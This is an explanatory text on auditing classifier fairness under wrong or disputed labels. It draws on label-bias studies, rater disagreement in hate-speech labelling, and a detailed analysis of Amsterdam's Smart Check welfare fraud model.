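Several small data problems can together make an audit uninformative. In one study using US census data, researchers trained a classifier to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and up to 5% of the population missing. With both allowances, the equalized odds gap could be as large as the metric permits.

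### Training a classifier on wrong labels

Owners sometimes train a classifier to satisfy a fairness criterion using labels that may be wrong. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) examine which criteria still hold when the classifier is applied to people whose true outcomes are known. In their model, a firm sets a score threshold for each group to maximize profit while keeping one rate equal across groups.

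| Error in the training data | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified people in the disadvantaged group have negative labels | Hold | Hold | Fail |
| Some unqualified people in the advantaged group have positive labels | Hold | Fail | Hold |
| The disadvantaged group's scores are too low | Fail in general | Hold only if the scores of qualified people are correct | Hold only if the scores of unqualified people are correct |

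The first two rows follow from the formulas at the start of this section, because Liao and Naghizadeh assume that label errors are equally common at every score. The error in the third row is a problem even for demographic parity, because a firm that measures one group's scores wrongly does not know how many people will pass a given threshold.

Satisfying a fairness criterion can still leave people worse off. When qualified members of the disadvantaged group are recorded as unqualified, the firm raises the threshold for both groups and turns away more qualified people from each. But using no criterion may be worse. In an experiment on US credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a fairness criterion, even fairly small errors led the most profitable rule to refuse every Black applicant. Each of the criteria prevented this.

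Similar patterns appeared in census and German credit data, with one exception. In the German data, where few people in the advantaged group had bad credit and the classifier already approved most good borrowers, true positive rates stayed equal despite errors in that group's labels. In some runs, enforcing a fairness criterion also made the classifier more accurate on correct labels, because it kept the classifier from fitting the errors too closely.

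Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers with no fairness criterion. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data but not in the test data. For five of their eight comparisons, the table shows the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points. The second column shows how well the other features predict a person's group, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

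| Data and groups | Features reveal group | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Neighborhood crime, by ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 |
| COMPAS, White and Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Census employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

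The gap grows most where the features reveal a person's group. A classifier trained on X-rays can tell women from men almost perfectly, so it learns that women seldom get a positive label. A classifier trained on the COMPAS or employment data cannot easily separate the groups, so the wrong labels lower its predictions for similar people in both groups. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely correlated with sex from the income data, the label errors did less damage.

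They also tried removing the disadvantaged group from the training data, which many researchers expect to cause unfairness. With correct labels, this had little consistent effect. When they changed 20% of the group's positive labels, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Adding more records from a group is therefore a poor remedy if its labels are biased.

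Because these errors were random, an auditor whose test labels had the same kind of errors would still measure the true positive rates correctly and find the gap.

### An audit with fictitious job applications

In an experiment, researchers can make the groups equally qualified, so any average difference in the labels is an error. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an earlier field experiment on age discrimination. Economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 entry-level job openings in sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants for each job had comparable skills but were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers called back 19% of the youngest group and 14% of the other two combined.

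The researchers trained classifiers to predict these callbacks, as an employer might to automate its past decisions. Each classifier selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest predicted chance of a callback, matching the employers' overall callback rate. The researchers measured fairness as the younger applicants' false positive rate minus the older applicants'.

They then tried a common remedy for biased training data, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate. This seemed to work for a random forest trained on the balanced data. Its false positive rate was 3 points higher for older applicants, a slight advantage for them, when measured against the employers' recorded callbacks. But the rate was 4 points higher for younger applicants when measured against repaired labels. For a neural network, the gap on the repaired labels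 was 9.5 points in younger applicants' favor, which is the hidden disparity of roughly 10% that the paper reports.

The repair works as follows:

- Train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age group.
- For each applicant, predict the chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The difference estimates how much being young helps someone with that résumé.
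- Change one younger applicant's callback to a rejection, starting where youth helped most, and one older applicant's rejection to a callback.
- Repeat the last step until the callback rates are equal.

Also training the random forest on repaired labels reduced its gap from 4 points to 1.7 and lowered its score for ranking applicants by about one point. The balanced data were more misleading when the researchers introduced other distortions. In one test, they made Spanish, a skill employers valued, far more common among the younger applicants. The neural network then seemed to favor older applicants by 11 points on the recorded labels and younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

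The repair depends on strong assumptions. The callback rates should be equal here only because the economists designed the résumés that way. In an ordinary pool of applicants, one age group may be better qualified, and nobody would know when to stop changing labels. The method also changes the labels of one older and one younger applicant at a time, which assumes that employers wrongly called back as many younger applicants as they wrongly rejected older ones. If their only mistake was to reject qualified older applicants, the method changes correct labels for younger ones.

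The hardest assumption to check is that the random forest picks the right résumés, because each fictitious applicant had only one age. The published procedure picks the older applicants for whom being young would have made the smallest estimated difference. The stated aim requires the largest, so this may be a mistake.

The choice of résumés strongly affects the measured gap, as Sariola and colleagues show with an invented example. A classifier wrongly selects 30 of 100 younger applicants with negative labels and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 10 points. Correcting 20 labels in each group raises the gap to 31 points, but only because the classifier had selected 15 of the 20 people in each group whose labels changed. If it had selected 6 of the younger ones and 4 of the older ones, the same rates as among the other recorded negatives, the gap would have stayed at 10 points.

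The classifiers were also weak, since the résumés in the experiment did little to predict who would get a callback. Given one random applicant who got a callback and one who did not, the random forest ranked the first higher only about 58% of the time. The study covers one kind of discrimination in entry-level jobs, and its authors recommend testing the repair in simulations where the true labels are known. The study is still good evidence that equal callback rates in the training data do not make the resulting classifier fair.

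### Finding the error that would reverse the verdict

An auditor usually can't correct the labels, but can use a form of *sensitivity analysis* to find out how wrong they would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. The auditor states the conclusion and the gap that would overturn it, decides which kinds of label error are plausible, and assumes more and more of them until the conclusion changes. The auditor then compares the result with evidence about how common such errors are.

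The employer's file supports the verdict that able men and able women have the same chance of an invitation, 80%. Suppose that a 5-point gap would overturn it, and that the recruiters may have overlooked able women but made no mistakes about men. The women's true positive rate would be:

| Able women overlooked | If the classifier rejected them all | If it invited 20% of them | If it invited as many as possible |
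|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| 50 | 69% | 71% | 83% |
| 100 | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| 200 | 48% | 56% | 76% |

The first column shows that 20 overlooked women, about one in sixteen of the able women, could be enough to overturn the verdict that the rates are equal. The last column shows that 100 might not overturn it if the classifier invited them. With 200, the verdict must be wrong, because the classifier invited only 140 of the women without a mark and so rejected at least 60 of the 200.

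If the audit found a gap, the auditor works backwards. In this section's first example, the recorded false positive rate was 37% for women and 20% for men. Missed positives whom the classifier invited at the usual 80% rate would explain the whole difference if they made up

(0.37 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20)

of the women without a mark, or about 29%. That is 200 of the 700. If such errors are plausible, the gap is not good evidence against the classifier.

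The auditor then needs to know how many able women the recruiters overlooked, and how many of those the classifier invited. The auditor can estimate both numbers by having separate samples of invited and rejected applications reread. Suppose new recruiters, whose judgments we assume are correct, reread the applications of 70 of the 140 invited women without a mark and 70 of the 560 rejected women without one, and find 20 able women in each sample. Scaled up to the full groups, this gives an estimated 40 overlooked women among the invited and 160 among the rejected. The estimated true positive rate is (240 + 40) / (300 + 200), or 56%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This is far below the men's 80%, so 140 rereadings are enough to overturn the verdict.

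The men's labels need to be checked in the same way. If the recruiters also overlooked 100 able men whom the classifier rejected, the men's true positive rate would be 400 out of 600, or 67%, and the gap between the sexes would be smaller. The bounds apply to each group separately, so an auditor who doubts both sets of labels should compare the lowest plausible rate for one group with the highest for the other. The data may not support a verdict on error rates, but the 12-point gap in selection rates would remain.

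## When people disagree about the right label

The recruiters who overlooked able women made a mistake, because those women could do the job. Some labels cannot be checked against such a fact. Whether a joke about immigrants is toxic depends partly on who reads it, and two careful readers may give different answers without either being wrong. For such labels, the intended outcome, Y*, may not have a single value, in which case an auditor cannot estimate how many labels are wrong or put bounds on the true error rates.

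The main example is the moderation of online speech. A classifier flags posts as toxic or hateful, and the platform removes them or sends them to a moderator. The labels come from raters the developers pay to judge posts. A flag burdens the person who wrote the post, so writers care most about false positives, while the people a post attacks care about false negatives.

*Whose Ground is More Truth?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement among raters. Clearer instructions or a better rating form would remove the first kind, while the second follows the raters' identities and would persist. Many posts provoke both.

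### What a majority vote discards

Most datasets record the label that the majority of raters chose. This works well against accidental mistakes. If three raters each misjudge 10% of posts, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%.

That calculation assumes a right answer. Suppose instead that one group supplies a fifth of the raters, and its members all find an in-joke harmless while everyone else finds it toxic. A random panel of three will call the joke harmless only if it includes at least two members of the group, which happens about 10% of the time. With a panel of five, this falls to about 6%. Adding raters reduces accidental errors, but it also makes the smaller group's view less common in the recorded labels.

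Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) add in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that the outvoted raters may be the best informed, since people who have been targets of abuse can recognize hostility that others miss. They see the same risk in tasks that seem objective, such as labeling clinical data, where experts also disagree.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, kept every rater's answer. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The raters disagreed on 34% of the comments. One Moroccan rater called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55%. Each panel had two men and one woman, so the men could have outvoted the woman if the label had been decided by majority.

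### Raters inside and outside the targeted group

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, compared toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. They started with 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, including Black, Jewish and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A language model then wrote short conversations around the statements, which brought the total to 6,822 posts. The researchers recruited 828 raters in the United States. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

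Members and outsiders judged 27.5% of the posts differently. Usually the outsiders saw harm where the members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, members more often saw harm that outsiders missed.

Some of the 27.5% disagreement would occur between any two small panels. If 80% of all people would call a post toxic, two random panels of three, each deciding by majority, would still reach different verdicts 19% of the time. An auditor can measure this chance disagreement by shuffling the raters between the two panels and counting the disagreements again. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a group effect than their number, because chance would not make outsiders harsher than members about one group and more lenient about another. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) proposes a metric for how much of raters'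 polarization is explained by their group membership. In four datasets of hateful and toxic speech, race and gender generally drove the explained part.

Suvarna and colleagues scored existing classifiers against the members' labels. OpenAI's moderation tool matched those labels on 63.6% of posts, and the best general-purpose model of the time matched them on 69.7%. They then trained the same small model on three sets of labels. It reached 72.3% with the outsiders' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both panels and 75.2% with the members' labels. The last two results differ by about two of the 669 test posts.

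The researchers conclude that members' labels should be the standard. These scores cannot establish that, because the researchers used the members' labels to grade every model. The better argument is that they asked raters how toxic a post would be to the group, and members of the group have a strong claim to know that. Their claim would be weaker if the question were whether a platform should remove the post.

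Because a machine wrote the statements, that study concerns speech about a group, not speech by its members. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) studied reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Six transgender and non-binary raters judged each post twice, once as if the author belonged to the targeted group and once as if the author did not. Language models did worst on posts that showed signs of an author from the group. On these posts, no large model scored above 0.24 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate. The researchers drew the dataset from tweets that another classifier had already rated highly toxic, so the results give little indication of how often this problem affects ordinary posts.

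### Disagreement and carelessness

Raters might also disagree because some of them skim. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for signs of this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice.

The raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test portion, about half of the total. On 405 of these (42.6%), every rater labeled the post either hateful or offensive, and they disagreed only about which. On the other 545, at least one rater labeled the post normal. If a platform removes both hateful and offensive posts, only the disagreements over these 545 matter.

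Careless raters would be likely to highlight different words. For each pair of raters who labeled one of the 405 posts differently, the researchers divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. This overlap was at least 0.5 for 58% of the pairs and averaged 0.59, against 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

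The result is good evidence that the raters read the posts. It is weaker evidence against other mistakes, since a hasty reader would also highlight an obvious slur, and a rater can highlight the right words and still pick the wrong label. HateXplain has no information about who the raters were, so Muhumuza and colleagues cannot tell cultural differences from personal ones.

Bazaid and Zubiaga checked the raters of the Arabic comments more directly, by mixing 450 clear cases into the work. Each rater got between 95% and 100% of them right. When a comment from an earlier batch came back, raters repeated their first answer 93% of the time. The raters were attentive, but they still disagreed on a third of the comments.

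In *ToxiREX* by Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), raters reviewed their own disagreements about what 47 Reddit comments implied. Depending on the question, they attributed the disagreement to a plain error for 2% to 21% of the comments. Most of the other disagreements were between compatible answers or involved readings that the other raters accepted as defensible. Raters may be generous when they review their own work, and they had already agreed that all 47 comments were toxic.

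Disagreement among raters can by itself create an accuracy gap between groups. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the posts the raters agreed on and 58% of the posts they disputed. Neither training on the proportions of votes nor predicting each rater separately helped. If raters disputed 30% of one group's posts and 60% of another's, a classifier with these accuracies for both groups would match the majority on 73% of the first group's posts and 67% of the second's.

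The 58% also looks worse than it is, because when three raters split two to one, a rater picked at random from the three would match the majority only 67% of the time.

### The same flags against two panels

Suppose a classifier flags 30 of 100 posts by members of group B and 20 of 100 posts by members of group A. A general panel of raters calls 30 of B's posts and 20 of A's posts toxic. A panel of people from group B calls only 15 of B's posts toxic, and the classifier flagged 14 of those. A panel from group A labels A's posts the same way the general panel did.

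| | Group A, either panel | Group B, general panel | Group B, raters from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Toxic, according to the raters | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged and toxic | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| Flagged but not toxic | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 5 of 70 (7%) | 16 of 85 (19%) |
| True positive rate | 70% | 83% | 93% |
| Precision | 70% | 83% | 47% |

Using the general panel's labels, harmless posts by the two groups are about equally likely to be flagged. Using the labels from B's own raters, a harmless post by a member of B is two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one by a member of A. The flagging rates are 30% and 20% under both sets of labels.

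The labels do change the explanation of that 10-point gap. With B as the first group in the formula that splits a selection gap, 6 points come from base rates under the general panel's labels, 4 from true positive rates, and almost none from false positives. Under the labels from B's raters, nearly 10 points come from false positives and 3.5 from true positive rates, while base rates reduce the gap by 3 points. An auditor with only the general panel's labels would report that B's members write more toxic posts, while one with only the labels from B's raters would report that the classifier flags harmless posts by B's members too readily.

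### Scoring a classifier against several answers

The most direct option is to publish error rates against each group of raters' labels, as in the table. This shows whether a verdict depends on whose labels the auditor uses. It requires several raters from each group for every post, which is expensive and can harm the raters. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting from the targeted communities, but they warn that repeated exposure to abuse of one's own group is psychologically harmful, and they call for fair pay, free choice and mental-health support.

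The auditor can also score the classifier against each rater separately. On the Moroccan comments, the labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra matched those of the two raters who called more than half of the comments sexist 83% to 85% of the time, but matched those of the third, who called 35% sexist, only 73% of the time.

A different approach is to compare the classifier's score with the share of raters who chose the label. Bazaid and Zubiaga use the Manhattan distance, which for a yes-or-no label is

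distance = 2 × |share of raters who said yes − share the classifier predicts|.

If two of three raters call a comment sexist, a classifier that answers with a flat yes is 0.67 away from their votes, and one that gives a probability of 60% is 0.13 away. If all three raters say yes, the distances are 0 and 0.8. A cautious classifier therefore does well on disputed comments and badly on clear ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga found this pattern in most of their comparisons when they trained classifiers on the shares of votes. An auditor should report results for disputed and clear comments separately, and by group.

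The distance also ignores the direction of errors, and classifiers with similar scores can make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra scored only slightly higher on majority labels than classifiers the researchers had trained on the comments, but most of its errors were false positives. These were often religious advice about modest dress that all three raters had found unobjectionable. The trained classifiers instead missed subtler sexism. Leaving out the absolute value would help reveal this difference, because over-prediction would then count as negative and under-prediction as positive.

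The share of raters who call a post toxic does not show which raters did so. Suppose four members of a group and four outsiders rate a post. If every member says it is harmless and every outsider says it is toxic, the share is one half. It is also one half if two members and two outsiders say it is toxic.

Paired tests avoid much of the dispute by checking whether a classifier's decision stays the same when only the group mentioned in a sentence changes. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a collection of test sentences, of which 421 exist in matching versions for seven groups. All four models were more than 95% accurate, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. But for 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful sentences, depending on the model, the decision changed with the group. Two models missed hateful sentences about women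 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups. In 22 of the 30 sentences the first model missed, its explanation described hostility to women as personal dislike, or denied that it targeted a group, but described the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group.

People who disagree about how harsh a sentence must be to count as hateful can still agree that this is inconsistent. However, the test leaves out language that has no equivalent for other groups. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on the sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups, so the matched comparison excluded them.

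A paired test also assumes that equal treatment is correct. That assumption would be wrong if an auditor changed the author of a post instead of its target, because whether a slur is harmful can depend on who uses it. Dorn and colleagues collected two labels for each post for this reason.

| Method | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates against each rater group | Verdicts that depend on whose labels the auditor uses | Disagreement within each group |
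| Distance from the share of votes | Confident decisions on posts that people dispute | Which raters disagreed, and the direction of errors unless the auditor keeps the sign |
| Paired tests that swap group terms | Different decisions on the same sentence | Language specific to one group, and a threshold that is wrong for every group |
| Flagging rates | Groups whose posts the classifier flags more often | Whether any rater would agree with the flags |

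### Whether several labels remove the choice of a standard

*Perspectivism* is the view that datasets should preserve disagreement between raters as information. Its supporters object that a majority vote makes a moral choice look like a technical step. Xu and Jurgens (2026) agree in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that merging raters' answers is a choice about values. Publishing every group's labels seems to avoid that choice, since nobody is outvoted.

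But the platform must still keep or remove each post. Suppose the owner of the classifier in the example accepts the labels from B's raters and wants B's false positive rate to be no higher than A's 7.5%. The classifier can then wrongly flag at most 6 of the 85 harmless posts, so the owner has to release 10 of the 16 harmless posts the classifier now flags. The general panel found only 5 of B's flagged posts harmless, so it considers at least 5 of the released posts toxic. By the panel's labels, the share of B's toxic posts that the classifier catches falls from 83% to 67% or less. The owner has to decide whether the objections of B's raters or those of the panel count for more.

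*Jury learning* makes this decision explicit. It predicts how each rater would vote, and the operator must then choose the mix of raters whose votes will count. The operator can no longer present the result as a neutral majority.

The auditor makes similar choices when recruiting raters. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that people gain special insight into a group's oppression by reflecting on it and resisting it together. Some outsiders have done this and some members have not, so they reject the idea that any member can speak for the group. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups, and asking raters to explain their answers so that poorly supported ones carry less weight. They also argue that some minority opinions don't deserve to be preserved. These are sensible reasons to depart from a head count, but acting on them requires someone to judge who is well informed.

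Dividing raters by a single trait also loses information. *Whose Ground is More Truth?* criticizes most perspectivist research for doing this, because people's identities overlap. An auditor who reports women's labels and Muslims' labels separately may still hide what Muslim women think. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that individuals share the typical view of their group, and Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that their own group scores have the same limit.

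The errors that paired tests count also depend on a definition of hate speech. All four models in Wang and Song's study failed on the same 26 HateCheck sentences, 24 of which abused individuals or unprotected groups. The models treated such abuse as hate speech, and HateCheck does not. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's written definition to the instructions, the gap for women narrowed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigration status, and after it was added, one model missed more hateful sentences about immigrants. Its excess of misses for that group rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

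Using plural labels therefore shifts the choice of a standard to the people who recruit the raters, write the definition and set the threshold. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps without saying which result would be fair, so the choice often goes unstated. An auditor can ask the owner to state in writing, before seeing any results, whose judgment will set the standard and why.

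The auditor can also look for findings that hold whichever panel the owner chooses. In the example, the classifier catches a larger share of toxic posts by members of B than by members of A on both panels' labels. The share for B is 83% or 93%, depending on the panel, and the share for A is 70% on both. The claim that the classifier flags harmless posts by both groups at the same rate holds only on the general panel's labels.

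## A complete audit: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

From 2019 to 2023 the City of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a classifier for welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application first and sends doubtful ones to an investigator. The city wanted the classifier to do this first reading instead. After a public records request, the city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the journalists' method and figures.

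European data protection law barred the city from releasing individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The totals covered three datasets, eight ways of dividing applicants (by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood) and two versions of the model.

### The model and its label

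Smart Check computed a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use nationality, sex or age. It labeled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy". An investigator could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home.

City employees reviewed a flagged application before it could be refused. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of Dutch government algorithms, describes three steps. One enforcement employee checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision. A wrong flag could still delay a payment that the applicant needed, or lead to a home visit from an inspector.

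The model was meant to identify applications that would lead the city to pay a benefit unlawfully. The recorded label was a staff judgment that an application was worth investigating, and the city admitted that its labeling was open to subjective interpretation. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of these files were labeled worth investigating, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients.

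It is unclear what the label recorded. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that more than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. This fits the training data only if staff labelled some applications investigation-worthy even though the investigations found no wrongdoing, or if the 3,400 files were not typical. An auditor should ask the city which explanation is right, because in the first case the label measures suspicion as well as error.

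The label could also be biased by nationality, and the model would then have learned the bias. An internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). That analysis concerns fines and different staff, so it gives an auditor a reason to check Amsterdam's labels but no estimate of how many are wrong.

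### The rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants

Lighthouse Reports published four rates for the first version of the model. The last two rows of the table follow from them.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
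| Recorded base rate | 60% | 47% |
| True positive rate | 59% | 44% |

The wrongly flagged share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with a negative label. For non-Dutch applicants, the negative share is therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, and the recorded base rate is 60%. Subtracting the wrongly flagged share from the selection rate gives the correctly flagged share, 35.36%, and dividing that by the base rate gives a true positive rate of 59%. For Dutch applicants, the same steps give a recorded base rate of 47% and a true positive rate of 44%.

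Being flagged is a burden, so three of the published rates are worse for non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate is worse for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of their flags were mistaken.

With non-Dutch applicants as the first group, the formula that splits a selection gap attributes 8.8 of the 18.5 points to the difference in true positive rates, 7.3 to the difference in false positive rates and 2.4 to recorded base rates. With Dutch applicants first, the parts are 7.0, 9.5 and 2.0. Either way, about 16 points come from error rates and 2 from base rates, so the higher recorded rate of investigation-worthy applications explains little of the gap.

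That is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. A single threshold produces unequal error rates whenever the groups' risks are spread differently, as the COMPAS debate showed. The split also takes the staff's labels as correct, so it describes how the model's flags relate to the staff's opinions. If about one in five positive labels for non-Dutch applicants were wrong, the two base rates would be equal, and the entire gap would come from error rates. If staff had instead overlooked non-Dutch applicants who deserved investigation, the base-rate part would usually be larger than 2 points.

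### Which people the figures describe

Lighthouse Reports received results for the training and test data, a "pre-pilot" on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the live pilot in 2023. The four rates come without the name of the dataset they describe, which an auditor needs to know.

The smallest groups that reproduce all four percentages are 345 non-Dutch applicants, of whom the model flagged 183, 61 of them wrongly, and 1,599 Dutch applicants, of whom it flagged 553, 219 of them wrongly. Together they make 1,944 people, so the percentages cannot come from the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications.

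The figures probably come from the training and test data. Staff had marked more than half of those files as investigation-worthy, which is close to the base rates of 60% and 47%, and ordinary applications should have far lower rates. However, the figures also fit Lighthouse Reports' account of the pre-pilot, which says that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship, since 17.68 / 13.70 is 1.29. The match may be a coincidence, or the 30% may itself come from the training data. An auditor could confirm the source from the full set of totals, which the journalists published with their code.

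If so, the rates describe people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. The file leaves out applicants whom no caseworker doubted, so a false positive rate of 44% does not mean that the model would flag 44% of honest newcomers. The training data also included some of these records, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is.

The city could reasonably have compared groups among people under investigation, all applicants, or everyone entitled to a benefit. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues that fairness methods cannot determine what the reference population should be, or whether a distinction between groups is justified.

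### The metric the city chose

Amsterdam judged the model by what share of each whole group it wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that unfounded investigations harm people, so every group should face them at the same rate. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that metric too focused on the model's efficiency.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree that leads to the same metric. The user first chooses whether to compare selection rates or errors and, if errors, then decides whether the labels are trustworthy. If they are, and the decision is punitive, the user can compare false positives among everyone in the group, among the people flagged, or among the people who did not deserve a flag. If the labels are not trustworthy, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness. The city called its label subjective, so the label seems to belong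 on that branch. However, the handbook acknowledges that experts rarely agree on the causal model that counterfactual fairness needs.

The city's metric is practical because it requires outcomes only for flagged people, so nobody has to investigate the others. But it still depends on the labels of the people flagged, and it shows a smaller disparity than the false positive rate does. Among applicants with a negative label, meaning that staff considered them not worth investigating, the model flagged non-Dutch people 18 points more often. The gap in the city's metric is only 4 points because 40% of non-Dutch applicants had a negative label, compared with 53% of Dutch ones, so fewer non-Dutch applicants could count as wrongly flagged. If staff were too ready to suspect non-Dutch applicants, that bias would have reduced the gap the city relied on.

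An auditor who uses the handbook should check its formulas. It calls the selection rate "Positive Predictive Value", which is another name for precision, and its formula for equalized odds is the formula for precision.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. By contrast, the caseworkers' own process more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

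The city responded by *reweighting* the training data, which makes some records count more than others. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applicants who were not investigation-worthy.

Reweighting usually gives each record a weight equal to the frequency its combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. With the counts above, a non-Dutch applicant with a positive label would count as 0.83 of a record and one with a negative label as 1.26. For Dutch applicants the weights would be 1.05 and 0.96, and both groups would then have a base rate of 49%. Reweighting therefore trains the model as if the groups were equally often worth investigating, but it leaves every label unchanged, including the wrong ones.

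On the city's metric, the adjustment almost eliminated the gaps between Western and non-Western nationalities and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The city concluded that the model treated groups more equally than its caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and went ahead with the pilot.

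In the pilot, the model flagged live applications, with real consequences for applicants. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The gaps reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers'. Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for the city, stopped the project at the end of November 2023.

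### Why the gaps reversed

The pilot flagged too few people for small differences to mean much. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If women's risk of being wrongly flagged were 22% higher than men's, the 95% confidence interval would run from 2% lower to 52% higher. The city did not need certainty to stop the pilot, since its aim was to show that the model did not discriminate. But an auditor could not conclude from such numbers that the model had become biased against women.

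Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because the model had learned from files in which investigation-worthy applications were far more common than in real life. This would explain the extra investigations but, as Lighthouse Reports acknowledges, not why the gap by nationality changed direction. A simple calculation suggests that the difference in base rates would have led the model to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and that something else must have changed. Suppose that after reweighting the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group in the training data. With base rates of 60% and 47%, the false positive rates, measured only among applicants who were not investigation-worthy, would be 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. If those rates held among live applicants, of whom only 7% in each group were investigation-worthy,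 the model would wrongly flag 32% of all non-Dutch applicants and 25% of all Dutch ones.

The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city tuned it on old data, and a correction that balanced those files could create a bias in the opposite direction among new applicants. This explanation is plausible for nationality but less convincing for sex, because the gap between men and women also reversed, even though the city had not tried to correct it.

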